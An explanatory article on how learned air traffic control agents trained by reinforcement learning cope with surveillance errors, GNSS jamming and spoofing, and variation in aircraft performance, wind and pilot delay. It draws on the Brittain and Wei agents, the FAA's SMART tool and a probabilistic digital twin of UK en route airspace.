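# Robustness of learned air traffic control agents to sensor and traffic noise

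## What learned air traffic control agents do and what their simulators leave out

Learned air traffic control agents are computer programs that learn in a simulator, mostly through reinforcement learning, to keep aircraft a safe distance apart. Researchers have built them for airliners in cruise and for drones and air taxis at low altitude. Most trained on exact aircraft positions, with simulated aircraft that followed every command. Real surveillance data arrive late, contain errors and sometimes go missing, and real aircraft stray from their predicted paths because of wind, weight, slow responses or a change of plan.

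Sensor noise is any difference between the true situation and the data the agent receives, including random error, bias, delay, missing reports and deliberate falsification. Traffic noise is variation in how the traffic itself behaves. An agent is robust if it keeps aircraft apart despite these disturbances.

### The controller's task

Air navigation authorities divide the sky into blocks called sectors and put a controller, or a small team, in charge of each. The controller follows the aircraft on a display and issues clearances, which are permissions or instructions to climb, turn or fly at a given speed. The pilot reads each clearance back by radio and then carries it out. Aircraft must stay apart by at least a set distance called the separation minimum. En route, this is typically 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally, and aircraft may pass closer than that only if they are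 far enough apart vertically. All miles below are nautical.

A conflict is a predicted breach of the separation minimum, and a loss of separation is an actual breach. Much of a controller's skill lies in spotting conflicts minutes ahead, when a small change of speed or heading is still enough to resolve them.

A learned air traffic control agent could work from the ground or from an aircraft. A ground-based agent receives surveillance data for a whole sector and either suggests clearances to the controller or sends them directly to many aircraft. An onboard agent steers one aircraft, using whatever information that aircraft can receive about its neighbours. Much of this information comes from ADS-B, the system by which aircraft broadcast their position and velocity. Onboard agents have drawn most interest for drones and air taxis, where planners expect more traffic than human controllers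 could handle.

### One conflict as a learning problem

Suppose two airliners fly at the same altitude on routes that cross at a right angle, both at 450 knots, or 7.5 miles a minute. Aircraft A is 45 miles from the crossing and aircraft B is 46.5 miles from it. If neither changes speed, they will pass about 1.1 miles apart in about six minutes. If B immediately slows by 30 knots, the closest distance grows to 3.3 miles, just above the 3-mile minimum that the early learned agents used.

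Reinforcement learning treats this as a sequence of decisions. The state is where the two aircraft really are and how they move. The observation is what the agent receives about the state, for instance B's speed and its distance to the crossing. The agent answers with an action (slow down, hold speed or speed up), the simulator moves both aircraft forward by a few seconds, and a reward follows, a number that is negative if the aircraft have come too close. The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action or into a probability for each action. Nobody writes rules for crossings into it. Training adjusts the network over thousands of simulated runs so as to raise the expected total

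E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Brittain and Wei (2019), in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, set γ to 0.99 and had their agents decide every 12 seconds. Six minutes is 30 decisions, so a penalty of 1 at the crossing weighs 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, at the moment when slowing down would still help.

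The training algorithm also has to connect the early decision with the late result, which it does with a value function, an estimate of the discounted total of future rewards if the agent keeps its current policy. The network learns this estimate as a second output. After a batch of runs, the algorithm compares the rewards that followed each action with the value predicted beforehand. It then makes actions that turned out better than predicted more probable, and the others less so. Proximal Policy Optimization, used in training the 2019 and 2020 agents described below, also limits each update. With Brittain and Wei's settings, shifting an action's probability more than 20 per cent from its old value in the favoured direction does not improve the training objective any further.

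The crossing also shows why noise matters. If B is half a mile nearer to the crossing than the observation shows, the same 30-knot reduction leaves 2.9 miles between the aircraft, which is a loss of separation. If the position is exact but B starts to slow one minute late, B covers an extra half mile in that minute, and the closest distance is again 2.9 miles. The sensor error and the cockpit delay reduce the separation by the same amount, but an agent would need different information to guard against each.

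Each aircraft in a busy sector can have its own agent. If the agents learn separately, each faces traffic whose behaviour keeps changing because the other agents are learning too, and training often fails to converge. Brittain and Wei instead trained one shared policy network on the experience of every aircraft. In use, each aircraft runs a copy of the network on its own observations, and the copies act differently only because their observations differ. This encourages cooperation, but it also means that every agent trained only with neighbours that followed the same policy.

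### The Brittain and Wei agents

The 2019 agents flew in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from TU Delft in the Netherlands. Each agent received its own aircraft's speed, acceleration and route, and its distances to the next intersection and the end of the route. It also received the same information for the three closest relevant aircraft, and the distance to each. The observation excluded aircraft on routes that never met its own and crossing aircraft that had already passed the intersection. Brittain and Wei found this exclusion critical for training to converge.

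Every 12 seconds the agent chose the minimum cruise speed, its present speed or the maximum cruise speed. It could not turn or leave its route. Its reward depended on d, the distance in miles to the closest aircraft:

- −1 if d was below 3;
- −0.1 + 0.005d if d was at least 3 but below 10;
- 0 otherwise.

The penalty therefore crept up from 0.05 just inside 10 miles to 0.085 at 3 miles, and then jumped to 1. Only the aircraft involved received it. (Brittain and Wei call any distance under 3 miles a "conflict"; in the vocabulary used here it is a loss of separation.)

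Brittain and Wei tested the agents in one sector with three routes and two intersections, and in another where two routes merged. Thirty aircraft entered per run, at random intervals of four to six minutes. Over 200 runs, an average of 29.99 aircraft got through the intersections without a loss of separation, and all 30 got through the merge every time. The standard deviation at the intersections was 0.141, which is what one loss of separation between two aircraft in one run would produce. These results are counts over 6,000 simulated flights per sector, under the conditions in which the agents had trained, so they do not establish the "safety guarantee" that Brittain and Wei write of.

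If an agent observes a fixed number of neighbours, designers have to find the right number by trial for each new sector. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020) replaced the fixed number with an attention network. The network scores every other aircraft using that aircraft's data and the agent's own, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It then takes a weighted average, so any number of aircraft fits into an input of fixed length. Because the weights add up to one, a false report about one aircraft also changes how much all the others count.

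The 2020 reward added a penalty of 0.001 for each speed change, so that agents would hold their speed when there was no threat. (The published distance coefficient of 0.05, ten times the 2019 figure, is probably a misprint, because it would turn the penalty between 3 and 10 miles into a bonus.) In three sectors, the agents averaged 29.99, 30 and 30 aircraft out of 30, while agents that picked speeds at random averaged 17.8, 10.4 and 17.5.

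Brittain and Wei presented their system as an automated controller, while Brittain and colleagues later presented theirs as an onboard system with much the same inputs and the same kinds of action. The difference is hardly visible in a simulator, but in operation it would determine which sensors feed the agent and whether its decisions reach the aircraft through a radio link and a pilot.

*Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, 2023) applied the approach to simulated air taxis flying at low altitude on helicopter routes over New York City. The routes had five stacked lanes between 400 and 1,600 feet. The agents made a decision every 4 seconds and could climb or descend as well as change speed. The heaviest penalty was for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which the study defined as an approach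 within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A horizontal position error of 300 feet is 60 per cent of that horizontal distance but under 2 per cent of the en route separation distance of three nautical miles (about 18,200 feet), so a result from one setting is weak evidence about the other.

### What the simulators left out

Agents achieved the near-perfect scores of 2019 and 2020 in simplified simulations. For example, they read exact positions and speeds directly from the simulator. A deployed agent would rely on radar or ADS-B reports, which contain errors and are slightly out of date when they arrive.

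The simulated traffic picture was also complete. Brittain and colleagues assumed in 2020 that every agent had the position and movement of all intruders (the other aircraft around it), and named ADS-B as a possible source of this information. In real airspace, some aircraft do not broadcast, some messages never arrive, and every receiver has a limited range. An agent trained only on complete pictures has had no chance to learn that there may be aircraft it cannot detect.

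In the simulators, manoeuvres began the moment the agent chose them. In real operations, the controller radios an instruction, the pilot reads it back and enters it into the autopilot, and a heavy aircraft then takes time to respond because of its inertia. Pilots also sometimes mishear or decline clearances. An onboard agent with direct access to the autopilot would bypass the radio and the pilot, but inertia would still delay the manoeuvre.

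Neither set-up included wind. Aircraft hold a set airspeed, but the separation between them depends on their speed over the ground. At a right-angled crossing, a headwind on one route is a crosswind on the other, so it slows one aircraft more than the other. A 30-knot headwind on B's route alone would put B 3 miles behind its expected position after six minutes, a distance equal to the minimum separation in these studies.

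The simulated aircraft were all Boeing 747-400s in the 2019 study and all Airbus A320s in the 2020 study. Real sectors mix fast jets with slower turboprops, and aircraft of the same type climb differently depending on their weight, which the controller usually cannot know exactly. The 2023 air taxi study added some variety by using two aircraft types and shifting each aircraft's starting altitude by a random amount of up to 100 feet. This shift was traffic noise rather than sensor noise, because it changed the aircraft's actual altitude without adding an error to the observed altitude.

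Density varied little because new aircraft always entered at the same range of intervals. Aircraft entering a route four minutes apart at 450 knots are 30 nautical miles apart, so the difficulty lay where routes met. Brittain and colleagues also ran their 2020 agents with 10 to 100 aircraft, without retraining, and performance held steady. But as they note, the entry interval sets the density, so adding aircraft mostly made the run longer. Real demand comes in peaks, and a storm can force several flows of traffic through one gap in the weather.

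Finally, every simulated aircraft kept to its route and ran the same policy. Real traffic includes pilots who turn to avoid weather and aircraft that are controlled differently. Researchers have since built more realistic test environments, including a digital twin of UK airspace, which is a simulator built from real operational data and checked against it.

Limiting the agents to three speeds made their task harder in one respect, since human controllers can also turn an aircraft or change its altitude. The other simplifications mostly made the task easier. Two of them, exact positions and immediate compliance with instructions, removed the margin that the half-mile error used up at the crossing.

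### In operation in late 2026

In the United States, human controllers still separate live traffic. The best-known AI system there, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), plans traffic flow. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, began using it on a limited basis around Washington on 21 September 2026. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the system uses 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict demand and bottlenecks hours, days or weeks ahead.

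On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route control centres. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists in Washington pass the system's recommendations to a national command centre, which forwards them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to act. The FAA credited SMART with rerouting 180 flights by that date, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, but these figures measure efficiency and not separation between aircraft.

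SMART was still in validation on 1 December. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that day that it runs apart from the systems in towers and en route centres and that controllers keep authority over separation. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* quotes Representative Rick Larsen, who called such assurances insufficient because aviation unions were telling Congress the opposite. WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union had said in September that it took no part in the design or testing.

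Michael McCormick of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University says no other country has a working tool like SMART, though Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, is testing one, according to iAfrica's *FAA's New AI Air Traffic Tool Faces Scrutiny After US Ground Stop*. His remark does not establish whether a learned agent separates live traffic anywhere outside the United States.

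## How errors enter the traffic picture

In real airspace, a satellite receiver or radar measures an aircraft's position, and the measurement passes through a data link and tracking software before an agent could use it. Each stage can add error or delay, and some kinds of error make conflict predictions far less accurate than others do.

### The aircraft's own report

An ADS-B transmitter usually takes its position and velocity from a receiver for GPS or another satellite navigation system (GNSS). In the US, eCFR's *§ 91.227 Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements* requires an airborne aircraft to broadcast its position and velocity at least once a second, and to transmit each position within 2 seconds of measuring it. The equipment must correct for any delay above 0.6 seconds by extrapolating the position forward. A broadcast that meets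 the rule can therefore still be about 140 metres behind an aircraft flying at 450 knots.

The aircraft also broadcasts indicators of the quality of its data, and the rule sets a limit for each:

- The Navigation Accuracy Category for Position (NACp) gives the accuracy of the position, which must be better than 0.05 miles (93 metres).
- The Navigation Accuracy Category for Velocity (NACv) does the same for velocity, with a limit of 10 metres per second.
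- The Navigation Integrity Category (NIC) gives a containment radius around the reported position, which must be under 0.2 miles (370 metres).
- The Source Integrity Level (SIL) gives the probability that the position error exceeds that radius. It must be at most 1 in 10 million, per flight hour or per sample.
- The System Design Assurance (SDA) gives the probability that a malfunction causes the aircraft to transmit false or misleading information. It must be at most 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

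The accuracy categories describe everyday error, while NIC and SIL together describe rare, large errors. MITRE, a US research organisation, compared ADS-B with modern radar. It found that a NIC of 5 (a containment radius under 1 mile) seemed adequate en route even under reasonable worst-case GPS faults, though the US limit is much stricter.

A change in quality can take up to 10 seconds to appear in the broadcast, or 12 seconds for NIC. An agent that decides every 12 seconds, as Brittain and Wei's did, could therefore receive a degraded position with an outdated quality indicator. Their agents' observations included no quality indicators, so the agents could not treat a doubtful report more cautiously than a good one.

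### Radar and multilateration

Primary radar detects energy reflected from the aircraft. Secondary radar sends an interrogation, and a transponder on board replies with the aircraft's identity and altitude. The time the reply takes gives the range, and the direction of the antenna gives the azimuth, or bearing.

*Surveillance Accuracy Requirements in Support of Separation Services* (Thompson and Flavin, 2006) describes the errors in radar measurements of range and azimuth. Range errors from timing are typically under 200 feet and do not grow with distance. Azimuth error is an angle, so the sideways position error it causes is proportional to distance. Older "sliding-window" radars estimate azimuth as the centre of a series of replies, with an error standard deviation of 0.23 degrees. Monopulse radars measure it from each single reply, with a standard deviation of 0.068 degrees. At 200 miles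 from the antenna, those angles correspond to sideways errors of 0.80 and 0.24 miles.

Thompson and Flavin simulated a million measurements of two aircraft that were truly 5 miles apart, 200 miles from the radar. The measured separation had a standard deviation of 0.80 miles with the older radar and 0.26 miles with monopulse, not counting any error from the display software. Controllers were using the older radar for 5-mile separation at the time. According to the FAA history that Thompson and Flavin cite, the limits of long-range radar were among the reasons for choosing the 5-mile minimum, although nobody derived it from an error analysis. The minimum therefore includes some allowance for sensor error, which an agent uses up if it aims for exactly 5 miles on the display.

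A radar also updates each aircraft's position only once per antenna rotation, which takes 4 to 5 seconds for short-range radars and 10 to 12 seconds for long-range radars. An aircraft at 450 knots flies 1.5 nautical miles in 12 seconds. If two radars measure two aircraft at different moments, the display can show a separation that never existed.

Multilateration calculates an aircraft's position from the small differences in when several ground stations receive the same transponder signal. Neither radar nor multilateration uses the aircraft's satellite receiver to determine position, so both can reveal that an ADS-B position is wrong.

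### Combining the sources

A tracker merges these measurements into one estimate per aircraft. In its simplest form, it predicts where the aircraft should be and moves that prediction part of the way towards the new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction).

The gain K lies between 0 and 1. A higher gain lets the tracker follow turns more quickly but also lets more noise through. For an aircraft in straight flight at a known speed, a gain of 0.2 cuts the standard deviation of independent measurement errors to a third, but the remaining errors have a correlation of 0.8 from one update to the next. An agent fed by a tracker will therefore receive errors that persist, even if the sensor's own errors are independent.

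ICAO, the UN aviation agency, advises designers to weigh each source by its accuracy, update rate and integrity. It also warns against applying corrections for radar's weaknesses to ADS-B data that do not have them.

The tracker in UK en route airspace combines primary and secondary radar, ADS-B and multilateration. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace for Training* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) uses the tracker's output as its simulator's surveillance data, which give each aircraft's position, altitude, heading and velocity about every 6 seconds. For 5-mile separation, EUROCONTROL requires a measurement interval of at most 8 seconds and recommends at most 6 (Alford, *EUROCONTROL Specification for ATM Surveillance System Performance*). EUROCONTROL was consulting on a new edition of this specification until 26 August 2026 (*Consultation*, 2026).

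The specification also covers long gaps, false targets and the time consistency of positions. Alford notes that providers assess performance at the controller's display. An agent that takes its data from another point in the chain would need an assessment at that point.

### Drones

Small drones share their positions through Remote ID, a broadcast of identity and location. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) points out that each Remote ID position comes from the drone's own GPS receiver, without the radar verification that airliners have. Multipath, the reflection of satellite signals off buildings, causes position errors of 10 to 60 metres in cities.

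An error of 60 metres is more than half of a 100-metre separation threshold. A drone also uses GPS for its own position, so if its receiver is wrong by 60 metres, every neighbour appears displaced by 60 metres relative to it, even if the neighbours report correctly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports that most research on drone conflict detection and resolution nevertheless assumes no sensor error.

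### Five kinds of error

The table gives a simple model of each kind of error, where pₖ is the true position at report k and zₖ is the reported one.

| Kind of error | Simple model | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random error | zₖ = pₖ + εₖ, with a fresh random εₖ each time | Jitter in radar range and azimuth |
| Slowly varying bias | zₖ = pₖ + bₖ, where bₖ = φbₖ₋₁ + ηₖ, φ is just below 1 and ηₖ is a small random change | Multipath, tracker lag |
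| Delay | zₖ = p(tₖ − L), the true position L seconds earlier | Processing, antenna rotation |
| Missing report | No zₖ, either with probability q each time or for a whole period | Blocked signals, jamming |
| False report | zₖ = pₖ + aₖ with probability R, where aₖ can be any error up to a set limit | Spoofing, equipment faults |

A misaligned radar fits the bias model with φ equal to 1 and no random change. A false report can also show an aircraft that does not exist. The European specification limits false tracks close to real ones.

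A delay of L produces a position error along the flight path equal to the aircraft's speed times L. At 450 knots, a 6-second delay produces an error of 0.75 nautical miles. If the delay is known, an agent can remove most of this error by extrapolating the aircraft's position, as long as the aircraft flies straight.

Extrapolation also fills short gaps. If an aircraft begins a turn with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared just after its last report, a straight-line extrapolation is off by almost 290 metres after 12 seconds. The pattern of the gaps matters as much as their number. If each report had an independent 5 per cent chance of going missing, the chance of losing any given five in a row would be about 3 in 10 million. Jamming for 20 minutes can remove 1,200 consecutive one-second reports, which would be practically impossible if losses were independent.

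Researchers who train agents against false positions usually choose the corruption probability R and the size limit themselves, so they have to report both with any result.

### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position, which mostly causes missing ADS-B reports. Spoofing makes the receiver calculate a false position, which mostly causes false reports. These are more dangerous because they can look normal. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) warns that spoofing sometimes triggers no cockpit alert. It lists false ADS-B positions and the loss of the onboard collision avoidance system as possible contributors to a mid-air collision. The quality indicators offer limited protection against spoofing because they come from the same aircraft as the false position.

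IATA, the airlines' trade association, uses data recorded on aircraft to count GPS signal losses. The rate rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1, and late reports could still raise it. IATA counted about 1.5 million losses over about 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. Because one flight can have several losses, the share of flights affected may be below 5 per cent. The count excludes spoofing, for which IATA is still developing a measure.

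Other counts show steeper growth than the 41 per cent rise in IATA's loss rate between 2023 and 2024. Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) gives increases of 67 per cent in reported jamming and 193 per cent in spoofing since 2023. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026) cites a report by OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, in which jamming and spoofing incidents rose from about 300 a day in January 2024 to over 3,000 a day that August. All the sources show an increase, but they count different events over different periods, so their figures cannot be combined into one growth rate.

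Receiver faults can outlast the interference that causes them. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. An airliner at 450 knots covers 225 nautical miles in 30 minutes, so it can carry the fault into sectors with no interference.

Interference also changes how aircraft fly. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) describes uncoordinated climbs, sideways and vertical deviations, and more requests for headings from controllers, and it assumes interference will continue for the foreseeable future. During interference, sensor noise and traffic noise would reach an agent together, so a test that adds only one at a time would miss this case.

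Backup systems usually limit the harm. On 9 November 2026, about fifty aircraft over the Netherlands had GPS disruptions for around 20 minutes, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Seven aircraft bound for Schiphol Airport reported problems but landed safely using other navigation systems. Dutch air traffic control considered jamming the likely cause and said there had been no safety risk. Small drones that depend on GPS for both navigation and surveillance would have far fewer backups.

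### From a position error to a wrong prediction

To predict a conflict, an agent needs the relative position dr, which is B's position minus A's, and the relative velocity dv, calculated the same way. If neither aircraft changes course or speed, the closest approach comes after a time

t = −(dr·dv) / |dv|²,

and the distance at that moment is

d = |dr + t dv|.

Here dr·dv is the dot product, which is negative while the aircraft are getting closer. If t is negative, the closest approach has already happened. If dv is zero, the distance never changes.

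In the crossing described earlier, if A flies east and B north, dr is (45, −46.5) miles and dv is (−7.5, 7.5) miles a minute. The formulas give t = 6.1 minutes and d = 1.06 miles.

A neural network may never calculate t and d explicitly, but errors in dr and dv limit any policy that relies on them. Suppose each aircraft's position error has a standard deviation of s_p along each axis, and its velocity error one of s_v. After T seconds, the velocity error has added T × s_v to the uncertainty. If all the errors are independent, the variances add up, and the two aircraft together double the total. The standard deviation of the predicted relative position along each axis is therefore

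√(2(s_p² + T²s_v²)).

The inputs below are illustrative.

| | Drones | Airliners |
|---|---|---|
| Position error, s_p | 30 m | 50 m |
| Velocity error, s_v | 1 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Time ahead, T | 60 s | 600 s |
| Spread of the prediction | about 95 m | about 1,700 m |
| Separation threshold | 100 m | 9,260 m (5 miles) |
| Spread as a share of the threshold | 95% | 18% |

The airliner prediction has a much larger error in metres but is far more useful. The following figures assume that the errors are normally distributed and that the spread applies to the passing distance. For two drones that will pass 50 metres apart, half the threshold, the prediction wrongly shows a safe passage about 36 per cent of the time. For drones that will pass 200 metres apart, it wrongly shows a conflict about 15 per cent of the time. For airliners, the prediction misses about one in 300 conflicts when they will pass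 at half their threshold, and it gives almost no false alarms when they will pass at twice the threshold.

Most of the airliner's spread comes from velocity error. Halving that error would nearly halve the spread, whereas halving the position error would reduce it by about a metre. Waiting also reduces the spread, to about 180 metres one minute before the closest approach, but by then there is little time to manoeuvre. Waiting helps less for the drones because their position errors alone leave a spread of 42 metres at the closest approach.

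These calculations cover only errors in the data. They assume that both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, so wind and pilot delay would widen the spread.

### Errors that cancel and errors that persist

The formula also assumes that the two aircraft's errors are unrelated. If both reports contain the same bias b, the agent calculates (r_B + b) − (r_A + b), where r_A and r_B are the true positions. The bias cancels, so the relative position is exact. If only B's report is biased, the relative position is wrong by b, no matter how soon the aircraft will meet.

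Thompson and Flavin allowed for a radar azimuth bias of up to 0.3 degrees. If one radar tracks two aircraft, the bias rotates both positions around the antenna by the same angle and leaves the distance between them unchanged. If a different radar tracks each aircraft from 200 miles away, each radar can misplace its aircraft by about 1 mile, so the displayed separation can be wrong by up to about 2 miles. In 2006, FAA rules generally allowed 3-mile separation only where a single antenna less than 40 miles away tracked both aircraft.

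Aircraft can also share errors in their satellite-derived positions. Two airliners near each other receive signals through much the same atmosphere, so part of their error has a common cause. Multipath error, however, depends on the nearest buildings, so two drones in different streets can have quite different biases. A shared bias still matters for avoiding terrain, buildings and closed airspace, because their positions do not shift with it.

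Errors can also be correlated over time. Averaging n independent errors with standard deviation σ reduces the spread to σ/√n. If successive errors have a correlation ρ that fades steadily with time, averaging n reports reduces the spread only as much as averaging about n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones, when n is large. For example, if a drone's position error has a standard deviation of 30 metres and a tracker that knows the drone's motion averages 60 one-second reports, independent errors would leave a spread of about 4 metres. With a correlation of 0.9, the 60 reports are equivalent to about three independent ones, and the spread is roughly 17 metres. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias.

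Correlated errors can distort velocity estimates less than independent ones. If an agent estimates velocity from two positions one second apart, independent 30-metre errors produce a velocity error of about 42 metres per second, whereas a constant bias produces none. A drifting bias is harmful, however, because a drift of 60 metres over one minute looks exactly like a real sideways speed of 1 metre per second, which is the whole velocity error assumed in the drone example. Alford illustrates the same problem with aircraft on parallel routes, where a series of errors in one direction can invalidate the controller's prediction.

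## How real traffic departs from prediction and how agents plan for it

Even if an agent had exact positions and velocities, it could not calculate where every aircraft will be ten minutes later. An aircraft's path also depends on its weight, the wind, the airline's procedures and the pilot, and surveillance data contain little information about these. The resulting prediction errors add to those from the sensors.

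### Why flights differ from their predictions

An aircraft climbs with the thrust it has left after overcoming drag. At constant speed, its rate of climb is

(T − D)V / (mg),

where T is thrust, D is drag, V is airspeed, m is mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose an aircraft flies at 220 metres per second with 30 kilonewtons of spare thrust. It climbs at about 2,200 feet a minute if its mass is 60 tonnes, and at about 1,900 if its mass is 70 tonnes. After five minutes, the two climbs are more than 1,500 feet apart. The real difference would be larger, because the heavier aircraft needs more lift and therefore has more drag.

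That is a large error by air traffic control standards. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK training course in which aircraft less than 5 miles apart horizontally must be at least 1,000 feet apart vertically.

Wind forecasts are another source of error. If the forecast wind along a route is wrong by 10 knots, an aircraft will be 1.7 nautical miles from its expected position after ten minutes. Two aircraft on the same track and in the same wind shift by the same amount, so the distance between them stays as predicted, but the distance between aircraft on crossing tracks may not.

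Descents are especially hard to predict. Pepper and colleagues, whose digital twin of UK airspace supplies much of the evidence below, attribute the variation mainly to airspace and airline procedures. Under one common clearance, the pilot descends "when ready" and must be level by a given waypoint, so the crew chooses when to start down. Two identical aircraft with the same clearance can be thousands of feet apart halfway through the descent.

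Pilot delay also affects climbs. An aircraft that climbs at 2,000 feet a minute but starts 30 seconds late is 1,000 feet lower than planned, which equals the vertical separation minimum. A pilot who mishears a clearance may respond promptly and fly precisely, but to the wrong altitude. Such errors are rare and large, so a model that only adds a little random variation to every flight will never produce one.

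Other events change which aircraft are in the sector. Flights depart late, storms close routes, military exercises take up airspace, and radios fail.

### Inherent variability and lack of knowledge

Engineers distinguish between aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent variability, and epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. Wind gusts and pilots' exact reaction times vary from one occasion to the next, so uncertainty about them is aleatoric. A controller's uncertainty about an aircraft's mass is epistemic, because the mass is nearly constant over a few minutes and the crew has a good estimate of it that the controller lacks.

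Prediction errors grow faster when they persist than when they vary independently over time. Suppose an aircraft's climb rate differs from the prediction with a standard deviation of 300 feet a minute. If the cause is an unknown mass, the error persists, and after five minutes the altitude error has a standard deviation of 5 × 300 = 1,500 feet. If the climb rate instead varied independently each minute, some of the errors would cancel, and the standard deviation would be √5 × 300, or about 670 feet. A simulator that draws a new random mass error at every step would therefore make long climbs look far more predictable than they are.

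An agent can also learn more about an aircraft during the flight. Once the aircraft has climbed for a minute or two, its track shows whether it is climbing slowly, and an agent that observes the climb rate can adjust its prediction. Before the climb begins, the agent has much less information. It therefore has to choose between issuing a clearance early with a large margin and issuing it later with better information but less time to correct it.

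### Why exact simulations teach the wrong margins

A deterministic simulator always produces the same flight from the same clearance in the same situation. Pepper and colleagues argue that many machine learning methods trained in one implicitly learn its precise, noise-free trajectories and perform poorly when real aircraft fly differently. They give this as a reason for building a probabilistic simulator, but do not compare agents trained with and without randomness.

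The reward function can lead an agent trained without noise to leave too little margin. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 for a loss of separation and a very small penalty for delaying a climb. In a deterministic simulator, a plan that clears the vertical minimum by 100 feet never incurs the large penalty, so the agent has no reason to wait until it can clear it by 1,000 feet. If the altitude at the critical moment instead varies normally with a standard deviation of 500 feet, the plan with 100 feet to spare fails about 42 per cent of the time and the plan with 1,000 feet to spare about 2 per cent. Training with this variation would teach the agent to accept the delay for the larger margin.

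The variation in training has to be realistic, however. An agent trained with a standard deviation of 250 feet might settle on a margin of 500 feet, which would fail about 2 per cent of the time in training. If the true standard deviation is 500 feet, the same margin fails about 16 per cent of the time. If the agent is trained with too much variation, it will delay aircraft or send them on detours unnecessarily.

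### A digital twin of London's en route airspace

Pepper and colleagues try to make the variation realistic by fitting it to recorded flights. Their digital twin, BluebirdDT, reproduces the airspace of the London Area Control Centre, which has 32 basic sectors. It uses data from NATS, the UK's main air navigation provider, on more than 20 million flights since 2016.

A user selects one or more sectors to simulate. Aircraft outside those sectors repeat their recorded movements. When a simulated sector takes control of an aircraft, the twin stops following the recording and generates the rest of the flight, and the agent can give the aircraft clearances. The agent therefore receives traffic in the same order and at the same altitudes as real controllers delivered it. The drawback is that recorded aircraft cannot respond to anything the agent does.

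The agent can issue many of the clearances that London controllers use, including headings, direct routes, flight levels, speeds and rates of climb. A simulated pilot carries out each clearance after a delay. Users can also create unusual events by making the pilot misinterpret clearances.

Each run uses two versions of the wind. The agent receives a forecast, while the simulator moves the aircraft with a "true" wind that the agent never receives. For past traffic, the forecast can come from the UK Met Office and the true wind from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and numerical models. An agent can therefore learn how wrong forecasts tend to be, and it cannot learn to rely on a perfect one.

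The aircraft model starts from EUROCONTROL's Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), which contains performance figures for each aircraft type and equations for the balance of energy. BADA gives one climb or descent profile for a given set of inputs. Pepper and colleagues replace its curves for airspeed, thrust and drag with random ones, in three steps:

1. They describe each past flight's curve as an average curve plus a weighted sum of a few typical deviations, a method known as functional principal component analysis. For airspeed v at altitude h, this is v(h) = v̄(h) + c₁φ₁(h) + c₂φ₂(h) + …, where v̄ is the average, the φ terms are the typical deviations, and the weights c differ from flight to flight.
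2. They fit a probability distribution to the weights. The distribution is a mixture of several bell curves, so it can represent distinct groups of flights.
3. For each new flight, the simulator draws a set of weights, builds the curves and solves BADA's energy equations with them.

The equations keep the results physically plausible, since a sampled aircraft cannot gain speed and height without the energy to do so. The weights apply to a whole curve, so an aircraft that climbs slowly tends to keep climbing slowly, as a heavy one would. The simulator does not sample mass, so the effect of extra mass has to appear as lower thrust or higher drag. For cruise, the simulator draws speeds according to how often they occurred in the past.

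Learning agents need a lot of this simulated traffic. The twin runs about 50 times faster than real time for a single sector, so 1,000 hours of traffic take about 20 hours to simulate.

All the randomness described here comes from the aircraft, the pilots and the wind. Pepper and colleagues do not describe adding error to the reported positions of simulated aircraft, so an agent trained in the twin would still need separate preparation for sensor noise.

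### How closely the generated descents match real ones

Pepper and colleagues illustrate their validation with descents by the Boeing 737-800. It is the most common aircraft in the London sectors, and descent is the hardest phase to model. They compared generated descents with real ones kept out of the training data, measuring how long each took.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two sets of times is 0.158. To calculate it, take any time t and find the share of real flights, F(t), and of generated flights, G(t), that have finished their descent by then. The distance is the largest gap between the two shares:

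max |F(t) − G(t)|.

At some point, the shares of real and generated flights that have levelled off differ by 15.8 percentage points. For example, 50 per cent of real flights might have levelled off but only about 34 per cent of generated ones.

The Wasserstein distance between the real and generated descent times is 31.8 seconds. For equal numbers of real and generated flights, this is the average difference when the shortest real descent is paired with the shortest generated one, the second shortest with the second shortest, and so on. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute loses about 1,060 feet in that time, so the mismatch is not negligible compared with the 1,000-foot vertical separation minimum. But the distance compares two populations and does not measure the error in predicting a particular flight.

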